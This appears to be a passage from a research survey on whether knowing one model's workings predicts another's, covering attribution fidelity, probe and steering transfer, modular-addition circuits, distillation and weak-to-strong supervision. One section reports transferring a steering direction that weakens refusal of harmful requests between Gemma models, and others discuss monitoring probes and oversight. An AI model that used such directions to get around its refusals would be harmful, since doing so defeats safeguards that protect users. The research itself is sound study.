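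On BoolQ, median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in all 55 pairs of models. Pairs of one open and one closed model scored slightly lower, at 0.669 and 0.404. The closest pair, two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, scored 0.956 and 0.826. Median attribution fidelity was only slightly higher for models from the same family (0.489) than for models from different families (0.439). When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the overall median attribution fidelity fell to 0.168.

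Random variation between runs explains very little of the shortfall. After running every model five more times, Chlenski and colleagues calculated that noise alone would still allow an attribution fidelity of at least 0.913 for any pair. They also estimated how much two models could agree without responding to what a sentence says, by shuffling one model's attributions among segments with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. After shuffling, r² was still 0.175, mostly because deleting the question pushes any model away from the answer it gave. On passage sentences alone, r² was 0.404 before shuffling and only 0.017 after. So the models overlap a fair amount in which evidence affects their answers, but far less than noise would allow.

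Attention was much more alike, with a median agreement between open models of 0.904 when averaged over layers and attention heads. Even the smallest Qwen, an outlier on most other measures, had a similar pattern to its larger relatives. But an open model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions, partly because attention weights are never negative and attributions often are. With the signs removed, average attention explained about 20% of the variation over all segments and 12% to 14% on passage sentences. The distance that a deletion moved the surrogate's state explained more, 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions on passage sentences. Matching attention was therefore one of the least informative signals available for judging whether two models work alike.

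### When the agreement is about the right answer

The 0.718 is partly due to how BoolQ is built. The r² between the log-odds of Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o is 0.66 over all prompts, but when the prompts are split by correct answer, it is only 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other.

For example, suppose two models both give log-odds of about +5 when the answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false", each with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 3. With equal numbers of each answer, the r² between their log-odds is about 0.54, even though one model's confidence doesn't help predict the other's once we know the right answer. This problem mostly doesn't affect attributions, because each one compares two versions of the same prompt, so the gap between "true" and "false" prompts cancels.

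Chlenski and colleagues recalculated both medians on subsets of the prompts:

| BoolQ prompts included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs with higher prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
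| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

The gap shrinks within each answer and reverses when both models are right. But keeping only the prompts where both models' log-odds have the same sign narrows the range of the log-odds, which by itself tends to lower a correlation, so the reversal doesn't show that models share reasons more than they share confidence. It is safer to conclude that the two measures are not on a common scale. The difference between 0.451 and 0.718 therefore means little, though the attribution result of 0.451 is still well below its ceiling of about 0.9.

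A separate test changed the instructions instead of the evidence. On 400 ANLI prompts, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had an average prediction fidelity of 0.840 under ten alternative system prompts, but the shifts those system prompts caused in each model's log-odds agreed at only 0.095.

These averages hide cases where a surrogate works well. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the BoolQ prompts by how strongly Qwen 2.5-14B's answer depended on a single passage sentence. In the top third, the most influential sentence was the same for Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance and 63% from picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question. On the other prompts, the match fell to 47%. Qwen's confidence did not help identify the prompts where it was a good surrogate. Qwen was least informative about errors it did not share, which are often what an auditor is looking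 for. When a closed model answered incorrectly and Qwen answered correctly, their top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third.

### Do networks converge on the same representation?

A more optimistic view is that good models end up alike inside because they all model the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes, even when one learns from images and another from text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are, findings about one model should increasingly apply to others.

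Larger networks can look more alike simply because of how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Many similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions in a representation, even when the two representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match. To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled which inputs corresponded across the two networks, recalculated the score, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

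After this correction, the trend towards convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs largely disappeared. Close neighbours still matched across networks. For example, an image network might place a photo of a tabby near one of a Siamese, while a language network places their captions near each other. But the distances between neighbours did not match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that comparisons of local and global similarity often change both the scale and the property being compared, so the dispute over what converges isn't settled.

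Barez and colleagues distinguish strong universality from weak universality, in which models use similar algorithms or recurring patterns but encode them differently. They warn that if only the weak form holds, even a complete account of one model's mechanism may not apply to another.

### Moving probes and steering directions

A more practical test is to take a probe or steering direction that works in one model and try it in another. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's internal states. A *steering direction* is a vector that researchers add to those states to change the model's behaviour. Neither can simply be copied, because two models usually have different numbers of dimensions and arrange them differently. Researchers therefore run the same text through both models and fit an affine map, which multiplies one model's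 states by a matrix and adds an offset to approximate the other's.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, moved directions between two Gemma 2 models, of 2 and 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, they found a direction in one model that weakened its refusal of harmful requests, mapped it into the other model, and got about the same effect as with a direction found in that second model. The two models share a family and a tokenizer, and the paper leaves open whether the method would work across families or much larger gaps in size. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports similar success in moving directions from Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters to one of 8 billion.

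Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, had more mixed results on the same pair of Gemma models. Directions that switch the language of a reply transferred well for some languages and poorly for others. They also started a computation in a small model and finished it in a larger one. With GPT-2, the combined model had a prediction loss of 3.08 (lower is better), compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the larger one. The map carried over roughly the information in the small model, but the combined model lost the larger one's advantage.

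A difference in size alone does not necessarily prevent transfer between models. In *VERS* (2026), a steering direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters shortened the reasoning of every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to 235 billion parameters, after its strength was tuned for each one. The small model's tool for describing internal states in words transferred less well, and its descriptions contained only a small signal specific to the larger models.

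Probes can also be transferred between models without fitting a map. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its angular distances from a few hundred reference examples, which gives every model the same coordinates. They score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On MMLU exam questions, a probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, close to the 0.960 scored by a probe trained on the larger model. But probes that predict whether a solution to a maths problem will be correct scored only about 0.52 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model scored about 0.79, so the model contained the information in a form that the transferred probes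 could not read.

How well a probe transfers between models seems to depend partly on whether it detects a property of the input or predicts the model's behaviour. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes among six models from four families. Probes for properties of the input, such as whether a prompt was unsafe, kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance performance. These probes detected more than surface wording, since they scored 0.95 on one set of harmful and harmless requests, while two ordinary text classifiers scored 0.76. For sycophancy, meaning that a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion, one type of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62 and another from 0.78 to 0.71. Some of this loss arose because the models gave in on different prompts, so even a probe that transferred perfectly could still predict the behaviour of the model it was trained on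 instead of the new one.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) directly compared reading with changing in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, using the concepts of truthfulness and positive sentiment. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance score of the target's own probes, while transferred steering directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own directions. Steering lost more in 11 of 12 comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker call this a tendency, because nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance, and some of the steering loss may come from imperfect maps. Reading and changing also differed inside each model. For truthfulness, the direction that best detected the concept had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference between the average "true" and "false" states, when both had the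 same side effect on unrelated text.

These successes are compatible with the low attribution fidelity on BoolQ. Two models can represent harmfulness in directions that line up, yet rely on different sentences when they answer a BoolQ question. Chlenski and colleagues show that if one linear map converted the surrogate's states into the target's and also matched their answer directions, the target's attributions would be a constant multiple of the surrogate's, and r² would be 1. The observed values rule out a close match of that kind for the answer direction, but not for other directions.

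The transfer experiments also don't solve the problem of closed models, because fitting a map or measuring distances from reference examples requires the target's internal states, which customers of a closed model can't see. This obstacle doesn't apply to supervision, because a developer who trains a student has access to the student's internal states.

### What is missing for supervisors and students

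None of these studies trained one model on another's labels. Some of the models may have learned from others' outputs before their release, but no experiment varied this, so the results cannot show whether supervision makes a student work internally more like its supervisor. The open models were not transparent either, because their weights are public but still unreadable.

The studies provide a baseline for cases where the supervisor is a language model. Two language models can have an attribution fidelity of about 0.45 on BoolQ even when neither supervised the other in the experiment. If a supervisor and its student reached the same figure, that alone would not be evidence that the labels had passed on the supervisor's reasons.

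## Same answers, different workings: modular addition and distilled networks

Few supervisors are easier to understand than the rule for addition modulo 113, which adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 50 + 90 gives 27. The rule covers every input and never gives a wrong label. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, so researchers can check a student on all of them. If understanding the supervisor ever tells us how a student works, it should do so here.

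### Adding with cosines

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs. The network soon memorised the training pairs, getting all of them right while still failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*. This did not happen without regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. A network trained on the same rule and labels can therefore either memorise the answers or learn a general method, depending on a training setting unrelated to the rule.

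Nanda and colleagues worked out the general method from the network's weights. The network places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle and adds by rotating. It does this on several circles at once, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers. The main network used five circles, with angles of 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn.

Take 50 + 90 on the first circle. The number 50 sits at 50 × 14/113 turns. Whole turns make no difference, which leaves 22/113 of a turn, or about 70.1°. In the same way, 90 sits at about 54.2°. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle (0.341 and 0.940 for 50, 0.586 and 0.811 for 90) and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

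cos(sum) = 0.341 × 0.586 − 0.940 × 0.811 ≈ −0.563

sin(sum) = 0.940 × 0.586 + 0.341 × 0.811 ≈ 0.827

These are the cosine and sine of 124.2°, which is where 27 sits on this circle. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and that point. The correct answer scores 1, but 35 is only one 113th of a turn away and scores 0.998, so this circle alone can hardly separate them. The other circles can:

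| Step of the circle (113ths of a turn) | Score for 27 | Score for 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The totals count every circle equally, but the real network weights some more heavily than others. With fitted weights, the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, whereas removing all the others improved it slightly.

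Someone who knew the rule could have predicted every answer the finished network gave, but would have had no reason to expect it to use cosines. Knowing the rule still helped indirectly, because a network's internals are much easier to understand when we already know exactly what the network computes.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks trained on the same rule can learn different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found a second procedure. They call the first one the Clock because it adds angles, as a clock's hour hand does. Three hours after ten o'clock, the hand is at 300° plus 90°, or 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock.

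The second procedure, the Pizza, averages the two positions instead of adding the angles. On a clock face, the average of the points for 10 and 3 is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, in the direction midway between 12 and 1. The average for 12 and 1 is in the same direction but much nearer the rim, while the average for 4 and 9 is on the opposite side of the centre. The averages for all pairs that add up to one o'clock lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can identify the answer from the pair of opposite slices that contains the average.

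The Pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the face, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because they average to the exact centre, where the slices meet. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks make up for this by using several circles, each of which works poorly for different pairs. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A Clock network cut down to three circles still got all of them right.

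The two procedures also produce different output scores. For inputs *a* and *b*, a possible answer *c* and a circle with frequency *w*, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks the scores as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle. In one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in each circle's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. A user who saw only the final answers could not tell a complete Clock network from a complete Pizza network, because both are always right.

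The rule and the training pairs were the same for both, but the architecture differed. Zhong and colleagues blended the network's learned attention with uniform attention, which treats all tokens alike. Networks with more learned attention tended towards the Clock, and wider networks needed more of it to learn the Clock instead of the Pizza. Many networks learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the paper leaves for later study.

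### One algorithm or several?

The Clock and the Pizza may still be two versions of one algorithm, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it down to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

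Each circle in the network produces a similar list, but without a sharp cutoff. In the example above, the circle with a step of 14 gives high scores to 27 and to its neighbours in steps of eight, such as 19 and 35. The other circles give high scores to different neighbours, and only 27 scores high on all of them. The exact theorem needs a modulus that splits into smaller factors. Primes such as 113 and 59 don't, so McCracken and colleagues call the networks' version approximate.

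They found the same building blocks in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain networks without attention. Most first-layer neurons followed a single wave, and replacing them with fitted waves generally left accuracy intact. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. They accept that the circuits can still be very different, just as two programs can search a graph in the same order while storing it differently.

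Other researchers disagree over whether this makes the two procedures the same. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also treats them as one calculation with different intermediate steps, while *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) still describes the Pizza procedure as qualitatively different. Much of the disagreement is about the level of detail at which the procedures are compared. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports something similar in small language models, where two training runs learned the same features but in rotated positions. Their internal states matched once the researchers undid the rotation, but their weights did not.

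The finer level matters to anyone who relies on the network, because only a Pizza network becomes less confident about nearly opposite numbers. Because the students share an algorithm, an account of one might apply to others trained on the same rule. But researchers found that algorithm by studying students, and the account is still incomplete. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the simplest networks use every available frequency, while those with an extra layer or trainable number representations use only a few.

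### Students that fail to copy their teachers

The labels in modular addition contain only the answer, whereas in distillation a *teacher* network gives the student a probability for every possible answer. For a photograph of a leopard, it might give 70% to leopard, 25% to jaguar and the rest to other categories. Developers often flatten these probabilities with a setting called the temperature, so that the unlikely answers count for more. The student therefore learns much more about its supervisor from each example, which should make it more likely to adopt the supervisor's way of working. The teachers are not transparent, but researchers can examine them with the same tools they use on the students.

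Even so, students often fail to copy their teachers' answers. Stanton and colleagues found much lower agreement on a harder image task, CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Teacher and student had the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible. Yet their agreement on new images stayed below 80%, even when the researchers added many synthetic images to the training set. As the extra images raised agreement, the student's accuracy fell. When the teacher was three networks combined, agreement and accuracy both rose, though accuracy only slightly.

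The main obstacle was that training did not find the copy. A smaller student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the images it was training on after 300 passes, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students at points between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started up to a quarter of the way along still disagreed with the teacher on many images, while those that started three-eighths of the way reached nearly 100% agreement. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference to agreement.

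Control students that learned from an unrelated teacher often agreed with the first teacher almost as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore comes from learning the same task.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* reports a weak correlation between agreement and performance in language models, using Qwen and Llama students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On six sets of maths problems, the rank correlation between students' performance and their agreement with the teacher's final answers ranged from −0.09 to −0.63, and only the two most negative values were statistically significant. None of the correlations on eight sets of commonsense questions was significant. The paper also measured how closely each student's written reasoning matched its teacher's wording, which predicted performance on the maths problems no better than agreement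 on final answers did.

The negative figures may describe improvement from distillation rather than accuracy. Elsewhere, the paper uses "performance" to mean that improvement when it reports that performance falls as students get larger. If the word means the same thing here, students who agree more with their teachers do not gain more from them, but they are not necessarily less accurate.

### Inside GPT-2 and DistilGPT2

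In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) examined whether a student model computes its answers the same way as its teacher. The teacher was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and the student was DistilGPT2, which has six layers and 82 million parameters. Both had to continue a sequence of numbers embedded in other text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2."

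Haskins and Adams measured success by the log-odds of the correct next number over the last number in the prompt. They tested attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. They disabled these components one at a time by replacing each one's output with its average output on scrambled prompts, and kept any whose removal cut the log-odds by at least 20%. They then tested the connections between components in a similar way. They worked out what each head did from the tokens it attended to, and matched feed-forward blocks by comparing the main directions in which their outputs varied.

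| What the head does | GPT-2 | Loss if disabled | DistilGPT2 | Loss if disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | 33% | Layer 2, head 4 | 88% |
| Moves them to the end of the text | Layer 7, head 11 | 42% | Layer 3, head 11 | 73% |
| Picks out the last number so that the model can add one | Layer 9, head 1 | 35% | Layer 4, head 1 | 78% |
| Detects repeated items | Layer 1, head 5 | 28% | None found | – |

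DistilGPT2, the student, kept three of the four functions and dropped one that helped its teacher, GPT-2. Two of GPT-2's feed-forward blocks, in layers 9 and 10, work out the next number, and one block in the student's layer 4 seems to do the job of both. The student has no close match for the block in GPT-2's layer 8, which hindered GPT-2 by slightly favouring a repeat of the last number.

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student is more fragile because it depends on fewer components. They also found larger average losses in the student in two other pairs of models. But the percentages in the table exaggerate the difference, because DistilGPT2's log-odds start at 3.75 and GPT-2's at 6.11, so the same loss is a larger percentage for the student. Disabling the head that moves numbers lowers the log-odds by nearly the same amount in both models, 2.7 in the student and 2.5 in the teacher.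 Disabling the head that detects numbers still lowers them much more in the student, by 3.3 compared with 2.0.

The head numbers are another reason for caution. Heads within a layer have no natural order, yet the three shared functions are in heads 4, 11 and 1 in both GPT-2 and DistilGPT2. With 12 heads per layer, they would match by chance about once in 1,700 times. It is much more likely that DistilGPT2 began with copies of some of GPT-2's layers, a common shortcut in distillation. One of the other pairs certainly began that way, since its student was made by removing layers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and training it further. The kept heads may therefore show which of the teacher's parts survived training, so we can't infer that the student learned to build them from the teacher's outputs.

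Haskins and Adams also propose an alignment score. They pair each teacher component with the most similar component in the student and average

similarity × (1 − |difference in importance|)

over the pairs, where importance runs from 0 to 1. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 score 0.945 on the number task. When number words replace the digits they score 0.940, even though DistilGPT2 now prefers the wrong word and GPT-2 the right one. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student and have different architectures, still score 0.765. It is hard to say what a high score means without a comparison model of DistilGPT2's size that trained without a teacher.

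### Where the student looks

Researchers can compare image networks using heatmaps that mark the parts of a picture that most affect the output. Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021) found in *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation* that a teacher and its student could have inconsistent heatmaps for the same image, and proposed training students on the teacher's heatmaps as well as its outputs.

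Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, tested ordinary distillation from ResNet-152 to ResNet-34, image classifiers of the same design with 152 and 34 layers. They used a coarse heatmap (Grad-CAM), which shows roughly which parts of the image influence the network's output, and a fine one (Guided Grad-CAM), which shows this at the level of pixels. They scored each heatmap against hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The *mass* score is the share of the heat that falls inside the outline. The *rank* score is the share of the hottest pixels that fall inside the outline, counting only as many pixels as the object contains.

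The student trained on a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. The table shows the undistilled student's scores, then the percentage change under each of five settings.

| Temperature | Weight on teacher | Accuracy | Coarse mass | Coarse rank | Fine mass | Fine rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistilled | – | 73.3% | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 74.0% | +5.9% | −0.9% | −8.6% | +5.3% |
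| 4 | 0.5 | 73.3% | −10.2% | −6.9% | −10.8% | −15.9% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 73.4% | −8.3% | −4.7% | −8.5% | −11.2% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 74.0% | +4.0% | +0.3% | −8.0% | +4.6% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 71.6% | −16.2% | −26.8% | −20.5% | −22.3% |

Czufarow and Babin conclude that distillation transfers the general area a network focuses on more readily than the fine detail. By the mass score, fine detail scored lower than in the undistilled student in all five settings, while coarse focus did not score lower in two of them. But the fine rank score rose in those two settings, so the loss of detail depends partly on the measure.

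The coarse result is less certain than it looks in the table. In the second setting, the distilled student's coarse mass score was 10% lower than the undistilled student's (0.082 and 0.092). In a separate experiment with the same two networks, it was 32% higher (0.083 and 0.063). The distilled scores are almost the same, so the reversal comes almost entirely from the undistilled scores. Fine mass fell in both experiments. All the students had trained on the same image collection before distillation, and none went through the extra training without a teacher, so the extra training itself may explain some of the changes.

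A score against human outlines also doesn't measure how closely a student's heatmap resembles its teacher's. The separate experiment gives some indirect evidence. Its three teachers had very different fine mass scores, at 0.339, 0.045 and 0.032, but their ResNet-34 students scored 0.185, 0.187 and 0.183, so the teacher seems to have had little effect on the fine detail in these students' heatmaps.

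In one pair, by contrast, a small vision transformer came within 0.001 of its larger transformer teacher on all four heatmap scores and within 0.2 percentage points on accuracy. This could be the clearest case of inheritance in the experiment, but such a close match could also mean that the same network was measured twice.

### When the student is stronger than the teacher

Most of these students were no larger than their teachers, whereas developers who use simple supervisors usually want the student to outperform the supervisor. Stanton and colleagues point out that a student can outperform its teacher only if it sometimes answers differently. If a teacher gets 70 of 100 questions right and its student gets 80, they must disagree on at least 10. Anyone who predicts the student's answers from the teacher's will be wrong on those questions.

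The teacher's mistakes may still help predict the student's if the student learns to copy them. Experiments in which weak models label data for stronger ones could measure how often that happens.

The findings about circuits are harder to extend to students larger than their teachers. DistilGPT2 had half as many layers as its teacher, so it had to merge or drop some of what the teacher's layers did. A larger student would not have to, so it might keep the teacher's steps separate or use a method that the teacher had no room for. In modular addition, increasing the width was enough to change the algorithm some networks learned from the Clock to the Pizza, though the addition rule stayed the same.

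There is little evidence that stronger students copy their supervisors more exactly, even though they should be able to. In the image tests by Stanton and colleagues, larger students matched their teachers hardly any better than smaller ones did. Among the language models in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, agreement with the teacher fell as student size increased.

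## A weak model labelling data for a stronger one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to find out how people might supervise AI models more capable than themselves. They had no such models to experiment on, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) they used a small language model in place of the person to label data for a much larger one. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong training*. The small model was a neural network, so nobody could read how it worked, but the researchers knew its answer to every question. Those answers are enough to test how much we can learn about a stronger student's answers from its supervisor's.

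Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that differed in size. In pretraining, the first stage of learning from a huge body of text, the largest had used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, often one at about the level of GPT-2, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with a perfect supervisor. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

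PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 80%, and the copy 90%. The gap is 30 points and the student has closed 20 of them, so the PGR is 0.67. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the copy scores 1.

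The students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, though by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks converted into two-way choices, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, while those closer in size to their supervisors could recover more than 40%. Students did worst at predicting which of several ChatGPT replies a person would prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap.

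Burns and colleagues think the students did well because they could already do most of these tasks after pretraining, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do. They therefore added a loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradict the labels. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

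### Which errors the students copied

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students often agreed with their supervisors on noticeably more questions than the supervisors answered correctly. The students must have copied some errors, because a student that learned only what its supervisor got right would agree with it only on correct answers. This happened on all three kinds of task when the researchers trained on the labels in the ordinary way.

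Students copied more errors as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had gone through the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the reply-preference task, but finding that moment requires the correct answers, so this is not a usable method. The increase in copied errors also means that two students of the same supervisor can differ in how closely they resemble it just because one trained for longer.

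Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, and the difference was greatest on questions the supervisor got wrong. Stanton and colleagues had found that image networks often fail to copy their teachers closely even when they have the capacity to do so, and Burns and colleagues suggest that something similar happens here. The confidence term reduced copying further. In a few settings, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

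How much a student copies its supervisor also depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues took correct labels and flipped enough of them to match the error rate of a real weak model. In one version they flipped labels at random, and in another they flipped the labels of the longest prompts. The students' results varied widely even though the labels were equally accurate. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training, because the errors had no pattern to learn. With the longest prompts flipped, students learned the errors even faster than they learned a real weak model's errors.

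This matters for readable supervisors, whose errors usually follow a pattern. The engineer's spam rule wrongly flags every raffle newsletter that contains "you have won", and a network can learn to do the same. A student might therefore copy a short rule more closely than it would copy a small neural network of equal accuracy. In that case, we would learn more about the student by reading the rule, but the student would also perform worse. The flipped labels are only indirect evidence for this, because the researchers did not train students on a complete hand-written rule.

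Human errors may be easy to copy for a different reason. Burns and colleagues point out that models become good at predicting what people will say because they are pretrained on human text, but GPT-4 does not learn in pretraining to imitate a GPT-2-level model. They warn that human supervision of a stronger model may therefore work less well than their results suggest.

On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers trained probes on correct labels to read the right answer from the large model's final internal states. The probes were right 72% of the time on the original model, 78% after it was fine-tuned on weak labels, and 82% after it was fine-tuned on correct labels. The 78% was well above the accuracy of the answers given by the model fine-tuned on weak labels. Weak labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to find inside the student, even on some questions it still got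 wrong. People could not have inferred this change from the supervisor's mistakes.

### A ceiling on agreement

As in distillation, a student can outperform its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. If each question has two answer choices, a student that is right 80% of the time must disagree with a supervisor that is right 60% of the time on at least 20 of every 100 questions.

| Per 100 questions | Highest possible agreement | 70% agreement | Independent errors |
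|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 55 | 48 |
| Only the supervisor right | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Only the student right | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 15 | 8 |
| Supervisor's errors that the student repeats | 50% | 37.5% | 20% |

If the supervisor is right on 60% of questions, the student is right on 80%, and their errors are independent, they are both right on 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of questions and both wrong on 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%, so they agree on 56%. If they agree on 70% instead, the student repeats 15 of the supervisor's 40 errors per 100 questions, or 37.5%, compared with 20% under independence. The student has then copied some of the supervisor's errors, though it still correctly answers most of the questions the supervisor got wrong.

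In general, the highest possible agreement is 100% minus the difference between the two accuracies, so the supervisor can describe the student less well as the student surpasses it. A student that is right 95% of the time can agree with this supervisor on at most 65% of questions, and a perfect student agrees on exactly 60%.

Suppose someone has to guess the student's answers in the 70% case. If she always gives the supervisor's answer, she will be right 70% of the time. If she always gives the correct answer, she will be right 80% of the time. Once she knows the correct answers, the prediction gain from also learning the supervisor's answers is zero. The correct answer is still her best guess where the supervisor is wrong, because the student gets 25 of those 40 questions right.

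She can still use them to predict where the student is likely to fail. The student is wrong on 37.5% of the questions the supervisor misses, but on only about 8% of those the supervisor gets right. She could also improve her guesses if she could identify a kind of question on which the student repeats more than half of the supervisor's errors. A readable rule might make that possible, as with the raffle newsletters. If nobody knows the correct answers, which is the situation the OpenAI experiment was meant to imitate, the supervisor's answers may be her best guide.

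### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Raw agreement is hard to compare across pairs of models, because it tends to rise with their accuracy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure they call error consistency. They count how often two models are both right or both wrong, and subtract the overlap expected from independent errors:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

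In the 70% case, κ is (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.32. Independent errors would give 0. This pair can't score 1, because the most they can agree is 80% of the time, which gives a κ of only 0.55.

Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems to use the same strategy. κ is undefined for models that never make a mistake, such as the complete Clock and Pizza networks, because the expected overlap is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

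Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted error consistency to language models. The original measure counts two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as agreement, and it doesn't account for how confident the models were. Their version, CAPA, fixes both problems. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each picked an answer at random according to its own probabilities. CAPA then averages this chance over the questions and applies the same correction for accuracy.

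For example, if one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and a second gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the models are almost identical, but a count of matching top answers shows complete disagreement. CAPA's observed agreement for them is 0.50. A third model that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has the same top answer as the second but is far more certain, and the observed agreement between those two is only slightly higher, at 0.51. With two options and no probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

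Goel and colleagues then trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the OpenAI team's language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. Students gained more on tasks where their errors before training were less like their supervisors'. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in gains.

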